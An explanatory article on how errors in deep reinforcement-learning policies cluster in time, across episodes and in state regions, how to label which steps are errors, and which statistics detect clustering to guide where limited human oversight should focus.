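# Temporal Clustering of Errors in Deep Reinforcement-Learning Policies and Where Human Oversight Should Focus

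## Policies, errors and what it means for errors to cluster

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a number that measures how well it is doing, and a learning algorithm then makes the actions that led to high numbers more likely. In deep reinforcement learning, the algorithm adjusts a neural network. Researchers have used this method to train programs that play Go and Atari video games and control simulated and real robots. These programs still make mistakes, and an average error rate doesn't show when the mistakes happen. A program that goes wrong on 2% of its steps may spread those errors out, or it may run flawlessly for minutes and then get nearly everything wrong for a second or two.

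Timing matters to anyone supervising such a program, because people can rarely watch all of it. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched every frame of a slowed-down Atari game for the first 4.5 hours of a program's training and blocked any action they found unacceptable. Saunders and colleagues concluded that the same method would take years of human time on other Atari games. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) describes an arrangement that needs less human attention, in which one team oversees several drones or self-driving trucks and attends to each only when a wrong action would do real damage. Whether that can work depends partly on when the errors occur. When does clustering let a limited amount of human attention prevent more errors, and what does the supervisor need to know to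 benefit from it?

### States, actions and values

Two tasks illustrate the vocabulary. In Connect Four, two players take turns dropping discs into an upright grid of seven columns and six rows, and the first to line up four of their own discs wins. In cart-pole, a classic control problem, a pole is hinged to the top of a cart on a frictionless track. The controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright.

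A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment. In Connect Four it is the position of every disc. In cart-pole it is four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. An *action* is a choice open to the program at that moment, such as dropping a disc into one of up to seven columns or pushing the cart left or right. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action from what the program observes. In these two tasks the program observes the whole state, but a robot with a camera observes only part of it. Some policies always pick the same action in the same state, and others draw at random from several. An *episode* is one run of the task from start to end, divided into *time steps* with one action at each. Murphy (2024) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that control engineers call the program the controller and the world it acts on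 the plant, and use costs instead of rewards.

The *reward* is the number that the program receives at each step, and the *return* is the total from some step onward. The Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* describes a version of cart-pole in which every step earns +1. The episode ends if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre. Otherwise the simulator stops it at 500 steps, so a perfect episode earns 500. In Connect Four, the reward comes only at the end of the game. Many training methods also multiply a reward by a discount factor slightly below 1 for each step it is delayed. With a factor of 0.99, in Murphy's example, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so discounting favours policies that reach the reward sooner.

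The *state value* $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the program follows a given policy from then on. The *action value* $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if the program first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) illustrates the two with chess, where $V$ scores a position under a fixed way of playing and $Q$ scores the position together with the next move. The difference, $Q(s,a)-V(s)$, is the *advantage*, the expected gain from taking $a$ first instead of following the policy from the start.

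Beating a bad habit is a low bar, though. Judging errors takes the optimal versions of the two quantities, $V^*$ and $Q^*$, which assume the best possible play from the next step on. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introductory guide to the field, gives the relation between them:

$$V^*(s)=\max_a Q^*(s,a)$$

The loss from taking action $a$ in state $s$ is $V^*(s)-Q^*(s,a)$, the difference between the value of the best available action and the value of $a$. An *error* is a step at which this loss exceeds a stated threshold. If several actions tie for best, none of them is an error.

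Suppose the pole is leaning right at step 100. After a push to the right, a good controller can keep the pole up for the remaining 400 steps, but after a push to the left, the pole will fall 20 steps later whatever the controller does. $Q^*$ is 400 for the right push and 20 for the left, so choosing left is an error that loses 380 steps. If the pole is almost upright instead, a good controller can recover from either push, so both have a $Q^*$ of 400 and neither is an error, even if one looks clumsy.

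### An error is not a failure

An error belongs to a single step. A *failure* is a bad outcome of a whole episode, such as a lost game, a fallen pole or a crash. Errors and failures often don't coincide, so a count of failures is not a reliable count of errors, even though failures are much easier to see.

Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained a Connect Four policy in the style of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself and searches ahead before each move. They then compared the policy's moves with those of an exact solver. In one game that they print in full, the policy played both sides, and 8 of its 39 moves were worse than the best available. The winner and the loser each made four of these errors.

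The eight errors also differed greatly in their effect. The first disc went into the wrong column, which turned a certain win into a certain loss, at least against a perfect opponent. By the solver's scores, five of the eight errors changed the result of perfect play from that position, while the other three only made a win slower or a loss quicker. The last error, at move 22, settled the game by turning a draw into a loss for the second player, who lost 17 moves later.

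A losing position does not guarantee a loss either. Over 60 such games, Kong and colleagues found 814 positions that were lost for the player to move, according to the solver. That player still won from 117 of them (14.4%) because the opponent erred in turn. A player can also lose without making an error, because the first player can force a win from the empty board even if the second player chooses a best move every time. This is why the researchers separate superhuman play (better results than people or strong programs) from perfect play (a best move in every legal position), and a policy can be far from perfect even if it is superhuman.

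The delay between an error and its consequence makes supervision harder. Saunders and colleagues call a bad outcome "locally avoidable" if changing course just beforehand would avert it. Losing a point in Pong, the video game version of table tennis, is often not locally avoidable, because by the time the miss is obvious, the critical error lies hundreds of frames back and nothing can save the point. Saunders and colleagues used only locally avoidable outcomes in their experiments so that the human overseer needed no skill at the game. It is also common for an action to make little difference. Grushin and colleagues point out that when the ball is far away, the paddle's direction may not matter because there is plenty of time to correct it.

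### Three ways for errors to concentrate

Errors can concentrate *in time*, so that an episode has long stretches without errors and a few with many. In the game above, all eight errors came in the first 22 moves, and three of them were consecutive. But one game is weak evidence, and this one left little room for error near the end. Replaying it shows that the last eight moves offered a choice of at most two columns, and the last two offered no choice. An *error cluster* is a stretch of steps with more errors than independent errors at the same average rate would produce, and identifying one requires a statistical test.

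Errors can also concentrate *across episodes*, with most of them occurring in a few bad runs. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied policies that had to keep a simulated humanoid on its feet. The typical policy fell about once in 110,000 episodes from ordinary starting poses, so a test of 10,000 random episodes would most likely have shown no falls. The researchers then trained a second network to predict falls from the starting pose, using records of earlier versions of the policy, which fell more often. For each test episode, they drew a batch of poses and ran only the one with the highest predicted risk. With this method, they needed a median of 33 episodes to find a fall. For a simulated car on randomly generated tracks, finding a failure took 1,000 episodes with random testing and 5 with the predictor. These are counts of failures, so they don't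 show how many wrong actions each bad run contained.

Finally, errors can concentrate *in a region of states*. Remman and Lekkas (2024), in *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering*, studied Mountain Car, a task in which a car in a valley must reach the top of the right-hand hill and may first have to back up the left-hand one to gather energy. Each step subtracted 1 from the return and reaching the goal added 100. The policy did poorly near the boundary where the car has barely enough energy to go straight up. From one starting point there, the researchers forced the first push to go left instead of right and let the policy choose every later action. The return rose from 17 to 22 because the car arrived five steps sooner, so in the terms above, the left push had an advantage of 5. From another starting point, forcing the first three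 pushes to the right raised the return from 37 to 41. The car reached the goal in all of these runs, so counting failures would not have revealed these errors.

None of the three implies the others, and some invented cart-pole policies show why:

- The sensor freezes for ten steps once per episode, at a random moment. The errors bunch in time. But every episode has its share of them, and the freeze can strike whatever the cart is doing.
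- The sensor works, but one pole in twenty is much heavier than any pole in training. The policy pushes the wrong way now and then throughout those episodes, at all angles and speeds. Nearly all the errors sit in 5% of the episodes, and they are not bunched inside them.
- The policy picks the wrong push whenever the cart crosses one narrow band of the track, which takes a single step and happens about every fifty steps in every episode. The errors are isolated in time and even across episodes, and yet they all lie in one small region.

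Real cases usually mix these kinds of clustering. A bad region produces a burst of errors if the system lingers there, and the humanoid's bad episodes were the ones that began in bad poses. Knowing which kind is present still helps a supervisor anticipate errors. Supervisors can mark a bad region on a map in advance, and if the errors fall in bad episodes, they can check the starting conditions. If errors bunch in time and share nothing else, the first error of a burst may be the only warning.

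### Twenty errors in a thousand steps

Two hypothetical policies each make 20 errors in 1,000 steps, an error rate of 2%. One makes an error at every fiftieth step, while the other makes its errors in two runs of ten, far apart. A supervisor can watch 50 steps, an *oversight budget* of 5%, and stops any error on a step that he or she is watching and ready for. The table shows how many errors the supervisor stops under four ways of using that budget.

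| What the supervisor does | Errors evenly spaced | Errors in two runs of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Watches 50 steps picked at random | 1 on average | 1 on average |
| Watches one block of 50 steps, placed at random | 1 | usually 0, at most 10 |
| Glances at every 40th step and stays while errors continue | 0.5 on average | 2.75 on average |
| Knows exactly when errors will come, but needs 5 steps to get ready on each visit | 8 | 20 |

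Clustering does not help a supervisor who picks steps without knowing where errors are likely. It even makes watching a single block less informative, because about seven blocks in eight would contain no errors and the second policy would look perfect.

The glancing supervisor does better because one error predicts the next. Each run of ten errors has a one in four chance of containing a glance, and a glance that lands in a run catches 5.5 errors on average, counting the one it lands on. When errors are evenly spaced, staying to watch after seeing one gains nothing, though spending the leftover steps at random would bring that supervisor back to about one error. These figures assume the person reacts instantly. If they need five steps to take over after seeing an error, the average for the clustered policy drops from 2.75 to 0.75, and if they need ten, the run ends before they take over.

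In the last row both supervisors have perfect warning, and their results differ because each visit takes up steps. Twenty separate errors need twenty visits of six steps each, and the budget covers only eight of those visits. The two runs need two visits of fifteen steps each, for a total of 30 steps.

To decide what to do, a supervisor needs to know not just the error rate but also whether the errors come in runs, how long the runs last, whether anything gives warning of them, and how many time steps a person takes to intervene.

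Published figures can conflate errors with failures. Grushin and colleagues write that supervising 5% of decisions could prevent roughly half of a policy's errors in Beamrider, an Atari shooting game. They measured a signal that is quick to compute from the policy's output, one step before the player's ship was destroyed in each of 100 episodes. The signal was in the top 5% of its values in 47% of cases for one policy and in 22% for a policy trained with a different algorithm. The loss of a ship is a failure rather than an error, and one step of warning leaves a person almost no time to act.

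## Deciding which steps count as errors

Nobody can test whether a policy's errors cluster without first deciding which steps are errors. That depends on the loss defined earlier, which for action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ is

$$L_t=\max_a Q^*(s_t,a)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)$$

Labelling a step therefore means comparing actions, which requires $Q^*$. Evaluators know $Q^*$ exactly only for small or specially designed tasks, where they can look up the best action. For other tasks, they can replay the episode from a saved state, trace back from a visible failure, or ask people to judge the step.

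### Looking up the best action

An *oracle* is a solver or table that gives the truly best action in a position. Chess has one for positions with few pieces, a table that programs build by working backward from finished games until every position with up to a certain number of pieces has a known result under best play. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) used a six-piece table to label moves by human players, counting a move as an error if it gave up a forced win or draw. Each label takes only a lookup, and the study covered 24.6 million positions from amateur games. The main constraint is storage. A seven-piece table takes more than a hundred terabytes, and most of a chess game is played with more than seven pieces on the board.

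A strong chess program's scores are a poor substitute for knowing the result each move leads to. Anderson and colleagues point out that a program may score one move above another even though both lead to the same result, so a lower score doesn't establish an error. The policy's own value estimates are worse, because a policy that always picks the action its network rates highest never makes an error by those ratings.

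Most control tasks have no oracle, so in *Learning from the Test*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared the policy under test with a second policy, the challenger. They trained the challenger on recordings of the tested policy, ran both from the same starting states, and reported a problem whenever the challenger earned more reward. In five simulated control tasks, including cart-pole and Mountain Car, they found an average of 2,518 such cases per task. Each case shows that the tested policy lost reward somewhere in the run, but not at which step. He, Shi and colleagues also conclude that the tested policy is close to optimal if the challenger doesn't earn more reward. That seems too generous, because the challenger learned only from the tested policy's recordings and may have the same weaknesses.

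### Replaying from a saved state

*Branched simulation* requires a simulator that can restore an earlier state. The evaluator restores the state at a given step, takes one of the available actions and lets the policy play on to the end. The evaluator repeats this several times for each action and averages each action's returns. The loss is the highest average minus the average for the action the policy chose. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) describes a version of this for training, called "vine" because short runs branch off a main one. *MAGMA-GEN* (2026) applies the idea to robots that handle objects, restoring the state before a suspect action and trying an alternative.

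Because the policy itself plays on after the branch, the result estimates

$$\max_a Q^{\pi}(s_t,a)-Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)$$

where $Q^{\pi}$ is the action value under the policy $\pi$ instead of under perfect play. This suits a supervisor who corrects one step and hands control back. But it also makes the label depend on how well the policy plays later. A strong move that the policy can't follow up looks like an error, and if the policy is going to fail anyway, nothing does. *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026) gives an example from a language-model agent that repairs computer networks. The researchers resumed each saved state four times, for 544 continuations in all. Another measure had marked 19 actions as clearly harmful, and branched simulation gave every one of them a score of zero. By the time an action first changed how far the network was from repair,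 the agent's success or failure was already close to certain.

Sampling error is the other weakness. Suppose a cart-pole policy that acts partly at random pushed left, and an evaluator runs 20 continuations after each push. The pole stays up for another 310 steps on average after the left push and 350 after the right, and single runs have a standard deviation of 100 steps. The estimated loss is 40 steps, with a standard error of

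$$\sqrt{\frac{100^2}{20}+\frac{100^2}{20}}\approx 32$$

The 95% interval runs from about −22 to 102 steps, so left may have been the better push. Cutting the standard error to 10 steps would take 200 continuations per push, or 400 to label one step and 200,000 to label a 500-step episode.

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* recommends using the same sequence of random numbers in every branch, which exposes every action to the same luck. If paired runs have a correlation of 0.9, 20 continuations per push are enough to reduce the standard error to 10. But the evaluator should draw new random numbers for each step, because one unusual draw could otherwise distort the labels of many neighbouring steps in the same direction and create a false cluster.

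Noise can also make the evaluator label good steps as errors. If both pushes are equally good, the one the policy didn't choose comes out ahead half the time, so with a threshold of zero the evaluator labels half of those steps errors. With seven equally good columns in Connect Four, the share rises to six in seven. The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, a problem that *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) calls *maximization bias*. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) describes a remedy that splits the data, chooses the best action with one part and measures its value with the other. This removes the false average loss between equally good actions, but it tends to understate real losses. Single labels also remain noisy, so it is safest to call a step an error only if the whole interval lies above the threshold, and to record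 it as undecided if the interval includes the threshold.

The saved state also has to be complete. To restart a robot policy from moments when it was failing, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *FailPoint-X*, had to restore the simulated objects and reconstruct the internal state of the gripper's controller from the preceding actions. In simulated driving, *CounterPlay* (2026) also stores the memory of every driving policy. If the simulator has hidden variables that the recording lacks, the evaluator must guess them, and *Selecting Belief-State Approximations in Simulators with Latent States* (2025) warns that one way of choosing the guess can fail under the most natural replay procedure.

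### Tracing back from a failure

An evaluator can save effort by starting from a crash or a lost game and searching backward for the action that caused it. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, explain why this is hard using a chain of states, $s_1$ to $s_n$, in which both available actions lead to the next state and reaching $s_n$ is a disaster. An observer sees things go wrong on the step from $s_{n-1}$ to $s_n$, but by then neither action could have helped. The action at fault is the one that led into $s_1$, which may lie many steps earlier. It is even harder to find because the same action may cause a disaster only occasionally.

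Shperberg and colleagues did not try to solve this problem. In their experiments, the program received immediate feedback on whether an action was catastrophic. They suggested that in practice people could run a simulator backward, or experts could investigate, as they do after aviation accidents.

The search needs a way to tell whether failure is already unavoidable from a given state. Tappler and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, call a state *bad* if every policy would fail from it, and a *boundary state* if it is not bad but one action can lead to a bad one. The culpable action is the one that leads from a boundary state to a bad state. For road traffic, *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (2024) calculates whether the car had any physically possible path that avoided a collision, assuming that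 the other vehicles moved as recorded. *SimPT* (2026) describes a more practical search for robots. After a failed run, a scripted expert tries to finish the task from the snapshot at the most advanced stage, then from earlier ones until it succeeds. *SimPT* collects these recoveries as training data, but the same search also narrows down the culpable action, which probably lies between the snapshot from which the expert succeeded and the next one.

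In a task without randomness, a lost state can never become winnable again, so the evaluator can find where the task was lost by repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining steps and discarding half of them. Nine tests are enough for 500 steps. If the task is random, each state has to be tested many times. By the formula that Tappler and colleagues use, an outcome with a 10% chance takes 22 repetitions to appear at least once with 90% confidence. An imperfect expert can also fail from a state that a better one could have saved. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, let a robot policy continue from saved states and defined its *point of no return* as the earliest tested state after which its estimated chance of success stayed at or below 10%. Because this measures only the policy's own chance of success, a skilled person might still have rescued the task later.

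Some failures require two mistakes. Suppose a car enters a bend too fast and then brakes too late, and correcting either mistake would have prevented the crash. *Who Broke the System?* (2026), written about language-model agents, identifies the error as the earliest step whose correction alone turns failure into success, which here is the fast entry. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, picks the last step at which choosing again still makes a measurable difference, which is the late braking. They disagree because the loss formula gives different results under $Q^*$ and $Q^{\pi}$. The fast entry caused no crash under $Q^*$, because a perfect driver could have recovered from it, but it did under $Q^{\pi}$, because this driver went on to brake late.

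Either rule identifies one step per failed episode, so tracing back can't show whether errors cluster within an episode. It also misses every error in episodes that ended well.

### Asking people

Real robots can't be rewound, but people can label recordings of them. In *ProTracer*, Dong, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to mark the moment when a robot first left every workable path to completing its task. In one recording, the gripper opened too early at 13.7 seconds, but the spill wasn't visible until 16.4 seconds. Six annotators spent more than 120 hours on the recordings, and they disagreed about the moment by an average of 50 milliseconds. But they had sensor readings next to the video and a written rule for each type of failure, so their agreement mostly shows that people can apply the same rule consistently.

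Li and colleagues considered the start of a failure too ambiguous to assign to a single frame, so their annotator marked an interval from the first frame at which the failure might have begun to one by which it certainly had. The annotator usually aimed for 10 to 40 frames. One person annotated a collection of 629 failures in 5.4 hours, so there is no measure of agreement between annotators. Such labels can't be used to detect clusters shorter than the intervals.

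The labelling instructions affect which errors are counted. Under the rule that Dong and colleagues used, a failed grasp doesn't count if the robot tries again and succeeds. In *AgentRoboCritic*, Du, Kuang and colleagues (2026) judged every action separately for robots controlled by a language model, and found at least one failed action in 49.8% of the successful episodes. They had the language model state its immediate aim with each action and judged the action against that aim, because many different movements can advance the same task. People labelled 400 actions to check an AI model that labelled thousands more. Judging actions by their stated aims misses bad plans, since an action that achieves a useless aim counts as a success. It also requires a stated aim, which most policies trained by reinforcement learning can't provide.

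### How large a loss makes an error

An evaluator can count as an error any action worse than the best one, or only an action that changes the outcome. In the Connect Four game described earlier, the first definition gives eight errors and the second gives five. The choice of definition can also reverse a comparison between two policies.

*Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?* (Raghu, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) studies a game in which the defender's correct move can be calculated. Pieces stand on levels numbered from 0 to $K$. Each turn, the attacker divides them into two sets. The defender destroys one set, and the pieces in the other move up a level. The attacker wins if a piece reaches level $K$. A piece on level $l$ is worth $2^{-(K-l)}$, its chance of reaching the top if the defender chooses at random. The defender can force a win whenever the pieces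 are worth less than 1 in total, and the correct move is to destroy the set that is worth more. An oracle can therefore find the correct move by adding up the values of the pieces in each set.

In a game with $K=3$, one set might have a single piece on level 2, worth 0.5, and the other might have pieces on levels 1 and 0, worth 0.375 together. If the defender destroys the second set, the piece on level 2 reaches the top and the defender loses. Raghu and colleagues call this a *fatal mistake* because it turns a forced win into a forced loss. If the sets are instead worth 0.375 and 0.25, destroying the lower-valued set is also the wrong move by the formula, but the surviving pieces are then worth 0.75 and the defender can still force a win. If only winning earns a reward, this mistake has a loss of zero.

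The researchers trained one defender by reinforcement learning, then trained a second network of the same design on the positions the first had met, each labelled with the correct move. The supervised network chose the correct move more often, but the reinforcement learner made far fewer fatal mistakes, particularly in games with many levels. The reinforcement learner also earned more reward at every difficulty setting, and its lead grew with the number of levels. A plausible reason is that supervised training penalised every wrong move, whereas reinforcement learning penalised only lost games. A supervisor who counted all mistakes would have watched the reinforcement learner more closely, even though it made fewer fatal ones.

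Counting only the errors that change the outcome can rule out clusters within an episode by definition. In a task without an opponent or randomness, success can become impossible only once, so each episode contains at most one such error. A threshold measured in reward, such as 20 steps of balancing, avoids this problem. It is best to fix the threshold before looking at the timing of the errors, then repeat the analysis with a lower and a higher one.

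### Clusters that come from the labelling

Even with a sensible threshold, the way an evaluator records errors can make independent mistakes look like a cluster.

Repeated actions can make independent errors look clustered. Many Atari agents choose a new action only every four frames. In one experiment in *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015), the game also randomly replaced some actions with the previous frame's action. Suppose a policy makes 2% of its decisions wrongly, independently of one another, and holds each action for four frames. If the evaluator labels every frame, the chance of an error is about 76% when the previous frame was an error and 0.5% when it was correct. Labeling each decision once and leaving out actions the game imposed avoids this problem.

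Researchers often smooth their measurements; *Increasing the Action Gap*, for example, plots the gaps between action values as averages over a rolling window of 50. If an evaluator used such averages to label errors, a single large loss could mark 50 steps in a row as errors. Labels should come from single steps, or from non-overlapping windows if single steps are too noisy.

**Steps after the position is lost.** Once failure is certain, no action can change the outcome. Recording these steps as correct makes the real errors seem concentrated early in the episode, while penalising every action that hastens the end may create a long run of errors. Anderson and colleagues removed positions that the player had already lost and positions where no legal move was an error. The same rule would remove the forced moves at the end of the Connect Four game. The evaluator should leave a gap where steps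 are removed, so that the steps on either side aren't treated as consecutive.

The effect of excluding unavoidable cases varies. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a test of driving models, marks a collision as unavoidable if no constant braking of up to 8 metres per second squared would prevent it. Half a second before the collision, 22% of the cases in one set and 28% in another were unavoidable, but excluding them changed the measured improvements by at most 0.2 percentage points.

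Comparing each step with an ideal run can count one mistake many times. If a robot drops a cup and carries on, an annotator using this method will mark all the later movements as wrong because the cup should be in the gripper. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) assigns each failure to the original error instead of a later consequence, and three reviewers check the choice. But it keeps only one main cause per episode, so it also discards any new mistakes the robot made afterwards. A better remedy is to compare each action with the best one available from the robot's actual state. Once the cup is on the floor, going to pick it up counts as correct, and continuing to pour counts as a new error.

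The loss formula does this automatically and provides a check. In a task without randomness or discounting, the losses in an episode add up to the difference between the best possible return and the actual return:

$$\sum_t L_t=V^*(s_0)-\sum_t r_t$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. In the earlier cart-pole example, the wrong push at step 100 lost 380 steps. The pushes during the 20-step fall lost nothing, because none could have saved the pole. The episode lasted 120 steps instead of 500, which accounts for exactly 380. If an evaluator's losses add up to more than the shortfall, some mistake has entered the count more than once. The check works only for losses under $Q^*$, because losses from branched simulation can legitimately overlap, as they do for the car that entered the bend too fast and braked too late.

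## Testing whether errors cluster in time

Labelling turns an episode into a string of zeros and ones, with $E_t=1$ if step $t$ is an error and $E_t=0$ otherwise. Looking at the string is a poor way to judge whether the ones cluster. If 20 errors fall at random among 1,000 steps, at least two will be adjacent about a third of the time, and people tend to read a pattern into that. *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy* (Ritzwoller and Romano, 2019) reviews experiments in which people underestimated how often random sequences contain streaks.

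An evaluator needs statistics whose value is known when errors are independent. If the measured value differs, some episodes may be worse than others, some phases of every episode may be harder, or one error may make the next more likely. Most of the statistics below respond to all three, so the evaluator also needs a way to tell these causes apart.

### Does one error predict the next?

The *stickiness ratio* is the chance of an error just after an error, divided by the chance of an error just after a correct step:

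$$R=\frac{p_{11}}{p_{01}},\qquad p_{11}=\frac{n_{11}}{n_{10}+n_{11}},\qquad p_{01}=\frac{n_{01}}{n_{00}+n_{01}}$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of times that label $j$ comes right after label $i$ in the same episode. A ratio of 1 means that an error carries no information about the next step. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports ratios of about 11 and 14 for language-model agents.

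The simplest process with a ratio above 1 is a *two-state Markov chain*, in which the chance of an error depends only on whether the previous step was an error. *Estimating the probability of failure when software runs are dependent* (Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill, 2009) models a program's passes and failures this way, and communications engineers use the same chain to model bursts of corrupted bits.

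Consider an invented policy with $p_{01}=0.001$ and $p_{11}=0.9$. The formulas in *Keep the bursts and ditch the interleavers* (An, Médard and Duffy, 2020) give its long-run behaviour:

$$\text{error rate}=\frac{p_{01}}{p_{01}+(1-p_{11})}=\frac{0.001}{0.101}\approx 0.99\%$$

$$\text{mean cluster}=\frac{1}{1-p_{11}}=10\text{ steps},\qquad \text{mean gap}=\frac{1}{p_{01}}=1{,}000\text{ steps}$$

A cluster here is a run of consecutive errors. Clusters last 10 steps on average, but one in ten lasts a single step and about one in eight lasts more than 20.

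The stickiness ratio of this policy is 900, but the ratio alone is a poor measure of how long the clusters last. A policy with $p_{01}=0.00001$ and $p_{11}=0.009$ also has a ratio of 900, and nearly all of its errors are isolated. It is better to report both chances along with the ratio. The ratio is also hard to estimate when clusters are rare. Only about ten clusters begin in 10,000 steps of the invented policy, so $p_{01}$ is estimated from about ten events and the 95% interval for the ratio runs from roughly 480 to 1,700.

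The ratio compares only neighbouring steps, so it can miss obvious clusters. If a policy alternates between wrong and right actions for 20 steps and then makes no errors for 1,000, the ratio is zero because no error comes right after another.

*Autocorrelation* extends the comparison to steps that are further apart. For steps separated by a lag of $k$, with $\hat p$ as the measured error rate and $N$ as the number of steps, it is approximately

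$$\rho_k=\frac{1}{(N-k)\,\hat p(1-\hat p)}\sum_{t=1}^{N-k}(E_t-\hat p)(E_{t+k}-\hat p)$$

Independent errors give values near zero at every lag. The alternating policy has a negative value at lag 1 and a large positive one at lag 2. For the two-state chain, the value at lag 1 is $p_{11}-p_{01}=0.899$, and each further step multiplies it by 0.899. The value is 0.34 after ten steps and 0.005 after fifty, so an error fifty steps ago gives almost no information about the current step.

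Autocorrelation assumes that the error rate stays the same throughout the record. If the rate drifts, errors are more frequent in some parts of the record than in others, and the autocorrelation comes out positive even if each error is independent. *A Framework for Initial Transient Detection and Statistical Assessment of Convergence* (2025), written for simulations of fluid flow, removes the start-up period before calculating the autocorrelation. Someone evaluating a policy may want to keep that period, because errors can be concentrated at the start of an episode.

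### Clustering makes an error rate less certain

Clustered steps partly repeat one another, so a long record can hold surprisingly little information about the average error rate. The *effective sample size* is the number of independent steps that would estimate the rate equally well. *A Framework for Initial Transient Detection and Statistical Assessment of Convergence* uses the formula

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{D},\qquad D=1+2\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right)\rho_k$$

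For 10,000 steps of the invented chain, these weighted autocorrelations add up to 8.89, so $D$ is 18.8 and $N_{\text{eff}}$ is about 530.

The expected number of errors in those 10,000 steps is 99. If the errors were independent, the standard deviation of the count would be

$$\sqrt{10{,}000\times 0.0099\times 0.9901}\approx 9.9$$

Clustering multiplies the variance by 18.8, which raises the standard deviation to about 43. The extra variation comes from differences in the number and size of clusters. The record contains roughly ten clusters, give or take three, and each averages 10 errors, with a standard deviation of 9.5. A few extra clusters or a couple of long ones can therefore add dozens of errors to the total.

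This matters when an evaluator compares two versions of a policy. Suppose one version makes 60 errors in 10,000 steps and the other makes 140. If the errors are independent, the gap of 80 is more than five standard errors, and the first version is clearly better. If both versions' errors cluster like those in the chain, the gap is about 1.3 standard errors, and the two versions could easily be equally good.

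Short tests are even less reliable. The invented policy has a 36% chance of making no errors in 1,000 steps, whereas a policy with independent errors at the same rate would make none in only about one of every 20,000 such tests.

### Counting runs and windows

The *runs test*, which Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz published in 1940, works on the whole string of labels. A run here is an unbroken stretch of identical labels, so the string 0001100 has three. Clustered errors produce fewer runs than independent ones. With $n_1$ errors, $n_0$ correct steps and $N=n_0+n_1$, the expected number of runs and its variance under independence are, as *Stopping criterion for active learning based on deterministic generalization bounds* (2020) gives them,

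$$\mu=1+\frac{2n_0n_1}{N},\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{2n_0n_1(2n_0n_1-N)}{N^2(N-1)}$$

A typical record of the invented chain has 10,000 steps and 100 errors in ten clusters, which makes 21 runs. Independent errors would make 199 runs on average, with a standard deviation of 2. The record's count is about 90 standard deviations below that average, so these errors clearly cluster.

A single episode rarely gives such a clear result. *Characterizing correlations of flow oscillations at bottlenecks* recommends having more than ten of each label before comparing the result with a normal distribution, and many episodes have fewer than ten errors. The test also misses clusters of errors separated by correct steps, because five such errors form five runs whether they span ten steps or a thousand. Since the test takes the number of errors as given, applying it to each episode separately cannot show whether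 some episodes have more errors than others.

Counting errors in windows catches the bunches with gaps. The evaluator divides each episode into non-overlapping windows of equal length, counts the errors in each one, and calculates the *variance-to-mean ratio* of the counts $C_j$:

$$\text{VMR}=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(C_j)}{\operatorname{mean}(C_j)}$$

If errors occur independently with a fixed probability $p$, the ratio is $1-p$, which is close to 1 when errors are rare. The ratio is lower when errors are evenly spaced and higher when they cluster.

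The result depends on window length. For the invented chain, the ratio is 7.2 with windows of 10 steps, 16.9 with 100, and 18.4 with 1,000. Short windows understate the effect because they cut clusters in two, while long windows capture it fully but leave fewer counts to average. *Introduction to Markov Chain Monte Carlo Simulations and their Statistical Analysis* notes that estimating a variance to within about 10% takes around 1,000 independent values, even when the values follow a normal distribution. Counts of clustered errors are much more skewed, so estimating their variance takes more values. Plotting the ratio against window length is the most useful approach, because the ratio levels off once the windows are considerably longer than the clusters.

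A high ratio shows only that errors are unevenly spread. It can come from a bad episode, which raises the counts in all its windows, or from a hard phase, which raises the counts in the same window of every episode.

### Hard phases and bad episodes

To look for hard phases, the evaluator lines up many episodes and plots the error rate against time. If $M_t$ episodes are still running at step $t$, the height of the curve is

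$$h(t)=\frac{1}{M_t}\sum_{i=1}^{M_t}E_{i,t}$$

where $E_{i,t}$ is the label of step $t$ in episode $i$. A peak at step 200 means that policies tend to go wrong around step 200. The curve doesn't reveal bursts that strike at a different moment in each episode, because averaging flattens them. The invented chain has a flat curve at 0.99%.

Episodes that end early can distort the curve. If the episodes with the most errors crash first, those with fewer errors remain at later steps, and the curve falls even though no episode has become safer. *ReCAPA* (2026) corrects for this in a related measure by weighting each surviving episode by the inverse of its probability of lasting that long. If only half of the episodes of a certain kind reach step 300, each survivor of that kind counts twice. The correction depends on knowing what made the other episodes end, and it can't work for a kind of episode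 with no survivors.

The *intraclass correlation* measures how much episodes differ from one another:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma_B^2}{\sigma_B^2+\sigma_W^2}$$

Here $\sigma_B^2$ is the variance of the underlying error rate across episodes, and $\sigma_W^2$ is the average variance of the labels within an episode. The result is 0 if all episodes have the same error rate and 1 if every episode contains only errors or only correct steps. It is also the correlation between the labels of two steps drawn at random from the same episode.

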